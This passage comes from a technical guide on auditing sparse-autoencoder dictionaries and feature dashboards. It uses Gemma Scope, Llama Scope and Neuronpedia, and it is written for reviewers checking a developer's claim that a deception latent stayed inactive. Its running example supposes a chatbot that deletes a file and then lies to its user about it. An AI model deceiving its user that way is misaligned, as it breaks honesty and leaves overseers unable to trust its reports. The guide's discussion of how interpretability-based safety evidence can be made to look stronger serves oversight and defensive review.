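Here H₀ is the model's loss when zeros replace the activation. A score of 1 means that the dictionary doesn't raise the loss, and 0 means that it raises the loss as much as zeroing the activation does. The score depends heavily on H₀. Suppose that the ordinary loss is 2 and the dictionary raises it to 2.162. If the dictionary reads the residual stream, and zeroing that raises the loss to 12, the score is 0.98. If it reads the output of one MLP block, and zeroing that raises the loss only to 2.5, the score is 0.68. A developer can make a dictionary look better by quoting the loss recovered for the residual stream, so a reviewer should ask for the plain increase in loss.

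An SAE's FVU also doesn't always predict how much it raises the loss. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly the same FVU at all three Gemma Scope sites, but a consistently higher loss increase for the residual stream, and McDougall and colleagues found the same for Gemma 3. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that this is because all later layers depend on the residual stream, so a small error there can raise the loss a lot. A single attention or MLP block contributes only a small part of that stream, and the model can tolerate a fairly large error in the block's output. At layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, an SAE in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* explained only 16.5% of the variance but raised the loss by only 1.1%.

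A forum post, *sae reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, compared SAE reconstructions with random points at the same distance from the true activation. The squared error was the same, but the reconstructions changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much, at every layer. Shrinkage did not explain the effect. The post doesn't identify the cause and calls for replication. If the result holds, a reviewer can't infer the loss increase from the FVU and has to run the model a second time to measure it.

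Training choices can also favour one of the scores. McDougall and colleagues gave a few of the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries a short extra round of training that penalises changes in the model's predictions as well as reconstruction error. These dictionaries will tend to have a smaller loss increase than ordinarily trained ones with the same FVU. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and concluded that reconstruction alone cannot rank dictionaries. They recommend comparing dictionaries only at the same average sparsity, on the same data, and with the reconstruction inserted into the model in the same way. McDougall and colleagues also write that researchers haven't agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

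### Scores on different kinds of text

Lieberum and colleagues tested their SAEs on 2,048 private sequences of 1,024 tokens and on parts of The Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. Within The Pile, the SAEs did best on DeepMind mathematics, a set of generated exercises with very regular wording, and worst on Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament in many languages. The researchers think the SAEs do badly on Europarl because most of the training text was in English.

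Differences in reconstruction quality between languages matter for safety tests because users often talk to chat models in languages other than English. If the developer's test included conversations in Polish or Greek, the dictionary may have reconstructed them poorly, and an inactive latent there would be weaker evidence than in an English conversation. The developer's average score for English text would not reveal this, but a reviewer can compute FVU and loss increase for each language.

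Reconstruction error also depends on the length of the test text. Lieberum and colleagues plotted error by position for SAEs at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. The error is close to zero at the start of a sequence and rises quickly over the first few tokens. For the attention SAEs it is essentially flat after 100 tokens, but for the residual stream it keeps rising for longer before it levels off. A test on 128-token pieces, like SAEBench's, therefore has a larger share of low-error early positions than a test on 1,024-token sequences. If a reviewer's error for a residual stream SAE is slightly lower than the published one, shorter test sequences may be the only reason.

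He et al. trained their SAEs only on the first 1,024 tokens of each document, then tested them on much longer ones. They took every document with more than 8,192 tokens from L-Eval, a public benchmark for long texts, and cut each one at that length, which gave them 166 documents and 1.3 million tokens. Over the last 1,024 positions of these documents, the mean squared error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. L0 could rise because the released dictionaries use fixed thresholds, as described above, instead of their original TopK form, which capped L0 at 50.

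A 12% higher error is fairly small, and He and colleagues think some extra training on longer text would reduce it. But sessions with current AI agents can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, far more than 8,192. Neither suite's developers have published scores for text that long, so a reviewer of such an agent would have to measure the error.

### Base-model dictionaries on chat models

He et al. also ran their base-model SAEs on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, using 4,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. For the wide layer-15 SAE, the loss increase was 0.090 (about 9% higher perplexity), compared with 0.162 (18%) on the base model. L0 stayed the same. Only the SAEs for the last layer got clearly worse.

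He and colleagues think the 0.090 arises because the chat model's later computation is less sensitive to a disturbance, so equally bad reconstructions would do less damage to its predictions. They explicitly don't read it as proof that the dictionary suits the chat model even better than the model it was trained on, though a developer could present it that way. The comparison changes the model and probably the text as well, so it can't show which made the difference.

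Lieberum and colleagues ran a more careful comparison on Gemma 2 9B IT, the instruction-tuned version of the 9B model. They had the model write 1,024 responses to prompts, and reconstructed the activations with both SAEs trained on the base model and SAEs trained on the tuned model. The base-model SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than the tuned-model SAEs did. Their FVU was also reasonable, but the two kinds of SAE differed more on that measure.

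They suggest that tuning a model for chat may mostly change how strongly it uses features the base model already had, and add a few chat-specific ones. A base-model SAE has no latents for the new features, so it can't reconstruct them. FVU counts everything missing from the reconstruction, so it gets worse. But the new features may have little influence on the next word, in which case the loss barely changes.

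In the running example, a chat model may have acquired a direction for misleading its user. That direction might matter a great deal in a few sentences and hardly at all for predicting ordinary words. A base-model dictionary could miss it entirely with almost no effect on the loss increase, and the omission would account for only a tiny part of the FVU. A low loss increase on chat text is therefore weak evidence that a base-model dictionary captures what tuning added.

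Lieberum and colleagues didn't train their chat SAEs on real conversations, a weakness in the comparison that they don't dwell on. They used the same pretraining documents as before, adding the markers that Gemma puts around a user's message and before the model's reply. The base-model SAEs almost matched these loosely adapted chat SAEs, but the gap might be larger with SAEs trained on real conversations. Gemma Scope 2 allows a better measurement, because McDougall and colleagues trained its chat dictionaries on the model's own responses.

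Inserting an SAE can even lower a model's loss. Lieberum and colleagues sometimes saw this with a base-model SAE in a chat model when they measured loss on the users' prompts instead of the model's responses. Developers tune chat models to write good replies, not to predict what users will type. A reviewer should therefore compute the loss only over the model's responses, because otherwise a poor SAE could seem to improve the model.

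### Mistakes in loading

A wrong scale can switch a latent off, as in the earlier example of the silent latent. Most such mistakes are visible in the three scores, but some still produce scores that look reasonable.

Reading activations from the wrong site usually produces an FVU near or above 1. Being one layer off in the residual stream is harder to spot, because each block adds only a small amount to the stream and the dictionary still reconstructs neighbouring layers tolerably. The reviewer can check by running the dictionary on the layers just before and after the intended one. If either gives a clearly lower FVU, the reviewer and the publisher have numbered the layers differently.

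To avoid scaling errors, it helps to know what the developer did to the weights. Lieberum and colleagues trained on activations divided by a constant C, and also subtracted the offset b_dec before the encoder. Afterwards they replaced three of the parameters with new ones:

b′_enc = C b_enc − C W_enc b_dec

b′_dec = C b_dec

θ′ = C θ

where θ is the list of thresholds. With these, the encoder's result for a raw activation is exactly C times what it was in training. The thresholds have also grown by a factor of C, so the same latents are active, with strengths C times as large. A reviewer who divides by C again, or whose code subtracts b_dec first as many SAEs require, makes the correction twice. When in doubt, the reviewer can multiply the activations by 0.5, 1 and 2 in turn and see which gives the lowest FVU at roughly the published L0.

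A latent's activation strength is meaningless without the scaling convention, so Lamsiyah and colleagues want researchers to record how they set the length of the decoder columns. If a safety report states that latent 8,041 never exceeded 3.0, the reviewer needs to know whether that value was measured at the scale of the published weights.

Special tokens can distort the averages badly. Lieberum and colleagues mention that the tokens at the start of a chat prompt have much larger activations than others, and neither the Gemma Scope nor the Llama Scope dictionaries were trained on the start token of a text. Suppose 127 ordinary tokens have a variance of 40 and an error of 10 each, for an FVU of 0.25. Adding a single start token at a squared distance of 10,000 from the average raises the FVU to 0.68 if the SAE reconstructs that token with an error of 9,000, and lowers it to 0.09 if the error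 is 100.

The reviewer should still include the start token in the input, because He and colleagues put one before every document during training, but should leave it out of the scores. The reviewer also has to choose whether to insert the dictionary's reconstruction at that position. Later tokens can read from the start token through attention, so a bad reconstruction there could raise the loss on all of them. Lieberum and colleagues state that they masked special tokens when averaging, but this doesn't specify whether to insert reconstructions at those positions. Two testers could choose differently and get different loss increases.

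Numerical precision matters least and is unlikely to explain a large gap. Computers can store each number in 32 bits or, to save memory, in a 16-bit format such as bfloat16. Lieberum et al. trained in 32 bits and found a negligible difference when they ran both the SAEs and the model in bfloat16. He et al. used bfloat16 throughout.

### Repeating the scores on public text

Like the main Gemma Scope scores, the chat comparison cannot be reproduced by outsiders, because Lieberum and colleagues took the prompts from the data that Google used to tune Gemini 1.0 Ultra, one of its closed models. They also sampled the responses at random, so even someone with the prompts would get slightly different text. Outsiders cannot reproduce OpenAI's reconstruction figures for GPT-4 either, since they lack both the data and the model.

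| Published score | Test text | What a reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Main Gemma Scope scores (Lieberum and colleagues) | Private pretraining text | Measure on other text |
| Gemma Scope by type of text | Parts of The Pile, public | Repeat closely |
| Base and chat SAEs on Gemma 2 9B IT | Responses to private prompts | Measure with other prompts |
| Main Gemma Scope 2 scores (McDougall and colleagues) | Private pretraining text | Measure on other text |
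| Main Llama Scope scores (He and colleagues) | 50 million tokens of SlimPajama, public | Repeat closely with a new sample |
| Llama Scope on the chat model | 4,000 WildChat conversations, public | Repeat closely with a new sample |
| Llama Scope on long documents | 166 L-Eval documents, public | Repeat almost exactly |

A reviewer who reruns the measurement on public text can still detect a false score if it is far from the true one, but would miss an FVU of 0.27 reported as 0.25. If a developer claims 0.10 and the reviewer measures between 0.30 and 0.40 on web pages, code, encyclopedia articles and formulaic mathematics, the developer would have to name a kind of text on which 0.10 is plausible. The reviewer can also test several dictionaries from the same suite. If all of them score about a fifth worse than published, the text is the likely cause. If one is far off while its neighbours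 match their published scores, something is wrong with that file or with its published score.

Third parties have already done much of this re-measurement for Gemma Scope. Karvonen and colleagues ran SAEBench on the SAEs with about 16,000 to one million latents for the 2B and 9B models, and Neuronpedia hosts an interactive page of SAEBench results. A reviewer who runs the same test on the same files should get close to those figures. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* also reports SAEBench results for Gemma Scope files.

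Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured how much scores vary between runs on six of SAEBench's tests. Chanin, who also co-wrote SAEBench, ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed, so any difference between runs was noise. For two single runs to differ reliably, the gap between their scores has to be at least about 3.93 times the standard deviation of the five scores.

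The threshold varies widely between tests. It is about 0.004 for the most stable ones and 0.035 for a test that measures the accuracy of a classifier trained on a single latent. Spurious correlation removal is among the noisiest tests. It checks whether switching off some latents can remove an unwanted association, such as the one between gender and profession, from a classifier. When the test switches off 500 latents, the threshold is 0.086 and the average score is 0.351.

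Chanin also compared a rerun of a Gemma Scope SAE with the published SAEBench results. The scores agreed to within 0.012, except for spurious correlation removal with 500 latents, where the rerun was 0.042 lower. Noise alone can make two runs of this test differ by 0.086, about twice that gap, so the gap is not evidence of an error.

Chanin trained several sets of SAEs and scored them at many points during training. Mean squared error separated the SAEs more clearly and fluctuated less than any other measure. In a set of very similar SAEs, only seven of 34 measures could distinguish the variants with any confidence, and four of those were reconstruction measures. A reviewer with time for only one rerun should therefore start with L0, FVU and loss increase. They take little compute, and a gap of a few per cent in them means more than a gap of the same size in most of the other tests. However,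 they don't measure whether the latents mean anything, and dictionaries for models with random weights can match dictionaries for trained models on some of the usual scores.

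## Feature dashboards and how to recompute them

When a developer calls latent 8,041 a deception latent, the public evidence is usually a single web page called a feature dashboard. Anthropic published dashboards for its own SAEs, and Callum McDougall reproduced the design in an open-source library called SAE Vis. Neuronpedia built its pages with that library, as *Announcing Neuronpedia* describes, and now lets visitors search more than 50 million latents and other directions.

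### From text to dashboard

Neuronpedia has a page for latent 15,847 of a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary, which reads the residual stream at layer 40 of the 27B chat model. The label is "plotly dash code" (Plotly Dash is a toolkit for building interactive charts). The page also lists the words that the latent promotes and gives its firing frequency, 0.008% of tokens. To make such a page, the publisher does the following:

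1. Choose a collection of text and cut it into prompts of equal length.
2. Run the language model on every prompt, run the dictionary on the activations, and store the latent's strength on every token.
3. Sort the prompts by the latent's highest strength in each and keep the top few, usually showing only the words around the strongest token.
4. Divide the number of tokens on which the latent is active by the total number of tokens to get the firing frequency, and sort the non-zero strengths into bins to draw a histogram.
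5. Multiply the latent's decoder column by the model's output matrix to find the promoted words.
6. Show some of these results to another language model, which writes the label.

A reviewer with the model and the dictionary can recompute most of a feature dashboard with free software. *SAEDashboard* (Decode Research, 2024) supports every SAE in the SAELens library. The user supplies the model, the SAE and a set of tokens, and the program creates a web page showing each chosen latent's activations and the words it promotes.

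| Panel | What a reviewer needs to recompute it | Choices by the publisher that can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest texts | Model, dictionary and the same text | Text sample, prompt length, number of texts shown, treatment of duplicates |
| Firing frequency | Model, dictionary and the same text | Text sample, prompt length, cut-off below which a strength counts as zero |
| Histogram of strengths | Model, dictionary and the same text | Text sample, cut-off, width of the bins |
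| Promoted words | Dictionary and the model's output matrix | Number of words shown, treatment of the model's last normalisation step |
| Label | The labelling model, its instructions and the examples it received | All three |

### The text sample

For the Plotly latent, Neuronpedia ran 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each, or about 122 million tokens. A frequency of 0.008% means that the latent fired on roughly 10,000 of them. The text came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant, which also supplied the prompts for training the chat dictionaries. For a base-model dictionary of Gemma 3 1B, Neuronpedia used 392,802 prompts of 256 tokens from a version of The Pile without copyrighted books and articles.

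Outsiders can therefore reproduce the dashboards much more closely than the main Gemma Scope 2 scores, which Google measured on private text. However, Neuronpedia gives only the names of the chat collections, not the exact prompts, and the page doesn't show whether Gemma wrote the replies or they are the original ones from other models.

Neuronpedia ran a Llama Scope latent at layer 17 on a much smaller sample of 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, about 3 million tokens in total. The latent's frequency of 0.001% corresponds to only about 30 tokens. A list of 20 top texts would cover most of its known firings and so be fairly representative, but a label based on 30 firings is fragile. A latent in the Gemma 3 1B dictionary has the opposite problem. It fires on 1.125% of tokens, or about 1.1 million times in its sample, so 20 texts would show about one firing in 57,000.

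A latent can look dead because of the sample. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran 10 million tokens of a public web corpus through the 131,000-latent Gemma Scope SAEs for the 9B model. With 256-token prompts, an average of 15% of the latents in each layer never fired. With 1,024-token prompts, the length used in training, the figure fell to 5%. With 256-token prompts from The Pile, which they consider closer to the training data, it was only 1%.

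Many lies are recognisable only because of something that came much earlier in the conversation. If a developer builds the dashboard from 128-token prompts, it may show no such lies even when the latent in the running example responds to them.

The developer could also leave embarrassing texts out of the list. Any text that activates the feature more strongly than the weakest listed text should also be listed, so a reviewer can look for omissions by rerunning the prompts. If the developer publishes the exact prompts it used but removes 20 texts that belong on the list, a reviewer who reruns a random tenth of the prompts has an 88% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the developer only names the collection, finding a stronger text doesn't prove an omission, because the text might come from a part that the developer didn't run.

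### Promoted words

Finding the tokens that a latent promotes does not require a text sample. The model's output matrix, called the unembedding, turns the final residual stream vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. EleutherAI computes a latent's scores as W_U d, where W_U is the unembedding and d is the latent's decoder column. The latent promotes the tokens with the highest scores.

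An invented vocabulary of three words has output matrix rows (2, 1) for "war", (1, 0) for "peace" and (−1, 0.5) for "tea". The dot products of these rows with the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the small dictionary above are 2.0, 0.6 and −0.2, so the latent promotes "war" most. A reviewer can do this calculation for a whole vocabulary in well under a second.

The result is an approximation because it ignores every layer between the latent and the output. The error may be small at a late layer, but at an early layer the remaining blocks can transform the direction into something else. A reviewer also has to account for where in the model the SAE was trained. The Gemma Scope attention SAEs read the heads' outputs before the attention layer's last linear step, so a reviewer has to apply that step to the decoder columns before multiplying them by the output matrix.

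For the Plotly latent, the top two promoted tokens are both spellings of "plotly", with scores of 1.13 and 1.12, and the next is "mapbox" with 0.70. No suppressed token has a score larger than 0.46 in magnitude. The Llama Scope latent at layer 17 has the label "percentage values and their significance in a medical or analytical context", but its top promoted token is "Podesta", with a score of 0.07. The next nine all score 0.06, and the suppressed tokens' scores are just as large in magnitude. The list is close to noise, so it neither supports nor contradicts the label. The latent may still respond to percentages and affect the output through later layers.

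### Where labels come from

The labels on Neuronpedia's pages come from different sources. A small Gemini model, gemini-2.5-flash-lite, labelled the Gemma Scope 2 latents discussed here, and GPT-4o mini labelled the Llama Scope latent for percentages. On another Llama Scope page, a user had requested a label from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which worked from the 20 strongest texts. Google published the weights for Gemma Scope 2, but Neuronpedia took on the labelling, so a wrong label there isn't a false claim by Google. That labelling was still under way in January 2026, after the weights had been published.

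Neuronpedia publishes the labelling method for Gemma Scope 2. For each top text, the labelling model receives the token on which the latent activates most strongly and the 24 tokens around it. It also receives the ten words that the latent promotes most. The match between the label "plotly dash code" and the promoted words is weaker evidence for the label than it looks, because those words were in the labelling model's input. To use the promoted words as an independent check, a reviewer needs a label generated without them.

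The published label for one transcoder latent of the 27B chat model is several hundred words of the labelling model's working notes, which break off before reaching an answer. The notes show that the model received the ten strongest tokens, but four were "locked" and two were "time", so the label had to be based on only six different words. Another latent has the label "M". With millions of latents, nobody can read every label before it goes online.

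The 24-token window is a serious limit for a concept like deception. If a chatbot deletes a file and, 2,000 tokens later, tells the user "I never touched that folder", a labelling model that sees only the last 24 tokens can't distinguish the lie from an honest denial. It might label the latent "denials" or "file management", or guess "deception" because the wording sounds defensive.

Another latent at layer 40 of the same chat model has a label, but its page gives a frequency of 0.000%. This rounded figure means only that it fired on fewer than about 600 of the 122 million tokens, so a reviewer can't tell from it whether the label is based on 500 firings or three.

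### A clean page for a messy latent

All numbers in this example are invented. A publisher runs 100 million tokens and finds that a latent fires on 10,000 of them, at strengths between 2 and 40. The 20 strongest texts all concern wars, and the label is "wars". A reviewer reruns the text, reads the firings at every strength and finds this:

| Strength | Firings | Firings on text about wars | Share |
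|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 40 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 20 to 30 | 400 | 340 | 85% |
| 10 to 20 | 1,500 | 600 | 40% |
| 2 to 10 | 8,000 | 560 | 7% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,600 | 16% |

The label fits 1,600 of 10,000 firings, or 16%. The page doesn't show this mismatch because its 20 texts make up only 0.2% of the firings and all come from the top row. The labelling model was given the same texts, so its label fits them. The histogram has a tall bar on the left because 80% of the firings are weak, but it doesn't show what the texts were about.

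The reviewer can discover this by reading a random sample of 100 firings instead of 10,000 texts. About 16 of the 100 would concern wars, give or take 7, which is far from what the page suggests. Collecting the sample takes little compute, because at a firing frequency of 0.01%, a million tokens contain about 100 firings.

A publisher can increase the share of firings that fit the label by raising the cut-off. If only strengths of 20 or more count as firing, 440 of 500 firings fit the label, or 88%. But this cut-off excludes 1,160 of the latent's 1,600 firings on war text. A developer who used the same cut-off in a safety test would have a more accurate label but would also record fewer firings, which would make it easier to claim that the latent stayed inactive.

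A reasonable defence of the label is that weak firings contribute less to the reconstruction. If the average strengths in the four rows are 35, 24, 14 and 4, text about wars accounts for about a third of the latent's total strength (22,300 of 66,100), which is twice its share of the firings but still a minority. He and colleagues also point out that TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries are designed to remove weak firings. But any firing that clears a JumpReLU threshold goes into the reconstruction, and a reviewer who counts firings in a safety test will count it whatever its strength.

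Paulo and colleagues found a less extreme, real case. When shown only the strongest examples, the labelling model described a latent as the concept of a buffer, meaning something that separates or protects. When shown examples of all strengths, it added "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character. Another model used each label to guess which texts would activate the latent, and got 74% right with the narrow label and 93% with the broad one.

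Sampling examples at every activation strength can also make a label worse. For a latent that responds to food and leftovers, a label based on the strongest examples led to 89% correct guesses. A label based on examples of all strengths was vague, describing prepositions and possession, and led to only 54%, barely better than chance. Labels from wider samples still scored higher on average, so a reviewer should read both kinds of example when a claim depends on one latent.

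Looking at more of the texts that strongly activate a latent also helps. *VISTA* (2024) ran 200,000 short machine-written captions through a Gemma Scope SAE for the 2B model and mapped the 4,000 captions that activated each chosen latent most strongly. That is far more than a dashboard shows, but still only the top 2% of the captions. The maps for three latents showed properties that the automatic labels had missed.

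Even a complete list of firings omits the text on which the latent did not fire. This omission matters a great deal when the developer's evidence is that latent 8,041 was inactive. Suppose that 5,000 prompts in the invented sample concern wars and the latent fires in 1,000 of them. The dashboard does not show the 4,000 it misses.

### How the releases scored readability

He et al. tested 128 random latents from each of six SAEs, 768 in total. For each latent, they sent the 20 texts that activated it most strongly to GPT-4o, which described the latent and scored it from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern without exceptions). They also checked some of the latents by hand and found about 10% uninterpretable. They did not try to separate scores of 2 to 5 by hand because the differences were hard to judge.

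He et al. acknowledge that they looked only at strong activations, so the invented war latent would have received a 5. Half of the 768 sampled latents came from SAEs of an older design, trained for comparison, and the rest came from the narrower residual stream dictionaries at layers 7, 15 and 23. The 10% figure is therefore at best a rough guide to the transcoders, the attention and MLP dictionaries, and the wide versions.

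For the original Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues repeat results from an earlier study that compared three SAE designs, using SAEs with 131,000 latents at three layers of Gemma 2 9B. Human raters judged the latents, and a language model used each latent's label to predict how strongly the latent would fire. The three designs came out about equal.

McDougall and colleagues replaced the raters with a guessing test. One model reads texts on which a latent fires and texts on which it doesn't, and writes a label. A model then gets the label with a shuffled list of texts and guesses which ones fire. In Gemma 3 1B, latents that fire less often scored slightly better. The description of the test omits how strong the chosen firings were, which can greatly affect the score. Suppose an invented label leads the guessing model to pick every text about a war. With 50 of the strongest firings, all about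 wars, and 50 silent texts on other subjects, the label scores 100%. With 50 random firings instead, it scores about 58%, because the model picks only eight of them.

Better tests include weak activations and harder examples of text that doesn't activate the latent. Neuronpedia offers a score that samples activations across the range of strengths, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also tests labels on texts that don't activate the labeled latent but do activate another with a similar direction. A label such as "wars" would have to separate war reports from, say, accounts of natural disasters. Paulo and colleagues compared several scores with human ratings of 81 labels and found rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.69 for the better scores. Automatic scores are therefore useful for sorting thousands of labels, but they can't settle a dispute about a single label.

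### Static pages and live pages

Reviewers can't run a static dashboard on new text, but they can still use it for a few checks. If a developer labels a latent "deception" and the strongest texts are about tax forms, the label is wrong. The words the latent promotes may also not match the label, and a firing frequency of 3% would be suspicious for a supposedly rare behaviour. But the reviewer has to trust the publisher about which texts it ran, which it kept and how strongly the latent fired on them. Even if the texts shown fit the label, 84% of the latent's firings could be unrelated to it, and the page wouldn't show this. The pages that companies have published for latents in Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are static dashboards.

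Pages for open-weight models can be interactive. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a visitor can type in text and immediately see whether the latent responds. A reviewer could enter the chatbot's false denial about the folder together with the whole conversation, then change the story so that the denial is true, and compare how strongly the latent responds in each case. Stored examples can't provide this comparison. The site can also list the latents that respond most to a visitor's text, which might show that a lie activates latent 12,306 instead of 8,041.

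It also helps to look at random latents. Neuronpedia's demonstration for Gemma Scope 2 focuses on safety-relevant latents of the 27B chat model, and its examples are among the more readable ones. The site's browsing page for the base model has a button that opens a random latent. Viewing 30 or 40 of these gives a more realistic idea of how often a label matches its texts.

Reviewers should be careful about entering confidential material, such as transcripts from a company's safety test, on the live site. Neuronpedia stores the activations from searches on custom text so that the results load faster later. Other visitors can't browse them unless the user shares the link, and the site doesn't store one-off tests of a single latent. It is safer to download the model and the dictionary and run the transcripts locally, which also lets the reviewer check that the site's activation strengths match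 those computed from the published weights.

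## What passing scores do not show

A reviewer could reproduce the developer's scores and find that most labels fit their latents even if the dictionary contains few directions that the language model uses. This is possible because a long enough list of directions can reconstruct almost anything.

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well even if the data has no structure. If activations have only two entries and a dictionary has 100 decoder columns spaced evenly around a circle, every activation lies within 1.8 degrees of a column. A single active latent can then reconstruct it with an error of at most 0.1% of its squared length. Real activations have thousands of entries, and even a million latents can't cover that many dimensions so densely. Researchers therefore have to measure how much of a score comes from coverage alone.

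### Synthetic data with known directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations with 100 entries each by adding up about 20 of 3,200 random directions at varying strengths. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data. For each true direction, they found the decoder column with the highest cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones).

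The tests covered four designs. TopK and JumpReLU work as described earlier. BatchTopK shares a budget of active latents across a batch of tokens, so some tokens get more than others. Matryoshka training requires the first latents to give a usable reconstruction on their own, while later ones add detail.

In the simpler setting, where every direction was equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. BatchTopK matched three of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8, while TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions.

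In the more realistic setting, some directions were up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three only 7–9%. The SAEs found almost only the most common ones. If they had found exactly the most common 8%, each of those directions would be active in at least 1 in 35 samples. A chatbot's lies are presumably much rarer, so a dictionary could have excellent reconstruction scores and no latent for lying.

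TopK's 99.9% is the best counterargument to this experiment. It shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions, so the other designs failed at a solvable task. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its hard limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. But the limit was also set to the right number of active latents, which nobody knows for a real language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another synthetic experiment in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% with 20 active latents to 23.4% with 50.

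Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic test in which some directions tend to occur together. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true direction and its best match was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others. TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where partly random TopK dictionaries scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. The synthetic result therefore does not show that Llama Scope, which used TopK, is better than Gemma Scope, which used JumpReLU.

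The way activations are scaled also affects what an SAE finds. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, made data by adding pairs of 16 known directions in eight dimensions. SAEs trained on the original data matched the directions with an average similarity of 0.84. When Xiao and Wilson stretched some axes by up to 100 times relative to others, the average fell to about 0.5, although the data still contained the same information. If a developer finds no deception latent at one site, a dictionary for a differently scaled site might still have one.

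### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

No one has a list of the true directions in a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore trained dictionaries that were unable to learn some of their weights and compared their scores with those of ordinary dictionaries. If a score depends on having learned meaningful latents, the restricted dictionaries should do much worse. They used three designs:

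- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder columns keep their random starting directions, and training adjusts only the rest of the dictionary.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder columns can move, but the training program pulls back any column whose cosine similarity with its starting direction falls below 0.8.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder rows stay random, so chance largely determines which texts activate a latent. Training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.

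The main experiment used the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each dictionary had 73,728 latents and was trained on the same 500 million tokens of web text. The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
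| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Sparse probing picks the latents that best separate texts with some property, such as being a positive review, from texts without it, and trains a simple classifier on them. A score of 0.5 is chance. Causal editing might replace the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check whether the model now gives Japan as the country Paris is in but still gives French as the language spoken there.

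Korznikov and colleagues also measured readability. GPT-4o mini labelled 200 latents per dictionary and used each label to guess which of 100 texts activated the latent. Half of the texts did, at varying strengths. The fully trained dictionary scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. In their summary, they compare 0.87 with 0.90 for readability, 0.69 with 0.72 for probing and 0.73 with 0.72 for editing.

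These summary figures make the random dictionaries look stronger than they are, because the figures come from different designs. The probing score of 0.69 is from the frozen decoder, which scored only 0.55 on editing, and the editing score of 0.73 is from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored 0.66 on probing. No single frozen dictionary came close to the trained one on every measure.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A column with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to it (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), while two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The columns could therefore turn substantially towards meaningful directions. This can't fully explain the scores, however, because the dictionary still scored 0.64 on probing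 and 0.68 on editing with a stricter limit of 0.95, which leaves a similarity of at most 0.31 to such a direction.

Which half of the dictionary is random also matters, because a latent's label describes the texts that activate it, and the encoder determines which texts those are. The encoder trained freely in both the frozen and soft-frozen decoder designs, so readable latents there are less surprising than they seem. In the frozen-encoder dictionary, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 for readability. The developer's claim that latent 8,041 never activated is also about the encoder, so the frozen-encoder dictionary is the most relevant comparison.

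The trained dictionaries usually did better than frozen versions in 30 comparisons across two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. They had significantly higher explained variance in all 30, and were significantly better in 21 on one-latent probing and 20 on editing. The gaps were often small, though, and with only three seeds each, the comparisons could easily miss a real difference.

Some scores barely differed between the dictionaries. On Llama 3 8B, the trained JumpReLU dictionary scored 0.53 on causal editing. One frozen-decoder version scored 0.49, even though its explained variance was zero and its probing results were at chance. The editing score averages two parts, whether the target fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same. An edit that changes nothing fails the first part and passes the second, so it scores about 0.5. A reported score of 0.53 is therefore almost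 uninformative without this comparison.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs. They think passing the standard tests may be necessary but isn't sufficient. They didn't test transcoders and don't claim the same gaps would appear there. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat random dictionaries as one of several controls that a claim about a latent's meaning should pass.

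Korznikov and colleagues found that a JumpReLU dictionary reached an explained variance of 0.80 in the first 5% of training, close to its final 0.86, while most decoder columns had barely turned from their random starting directions. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues started their crosscoders from trained single-layer SAEs. The decoder columns stayed fairly close to where they began, and McDougall and colleagues took this as a sign that the original latents were good approximations. But if random columns also stay close to where they began, this is weak evidence. The same doubt applies to the chat dictionaries, which started from base-model dictionaries. A latent may have survived because training moved it very little, even if the chat model no longer uses that direction.

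### Dictionaries for models with random weights

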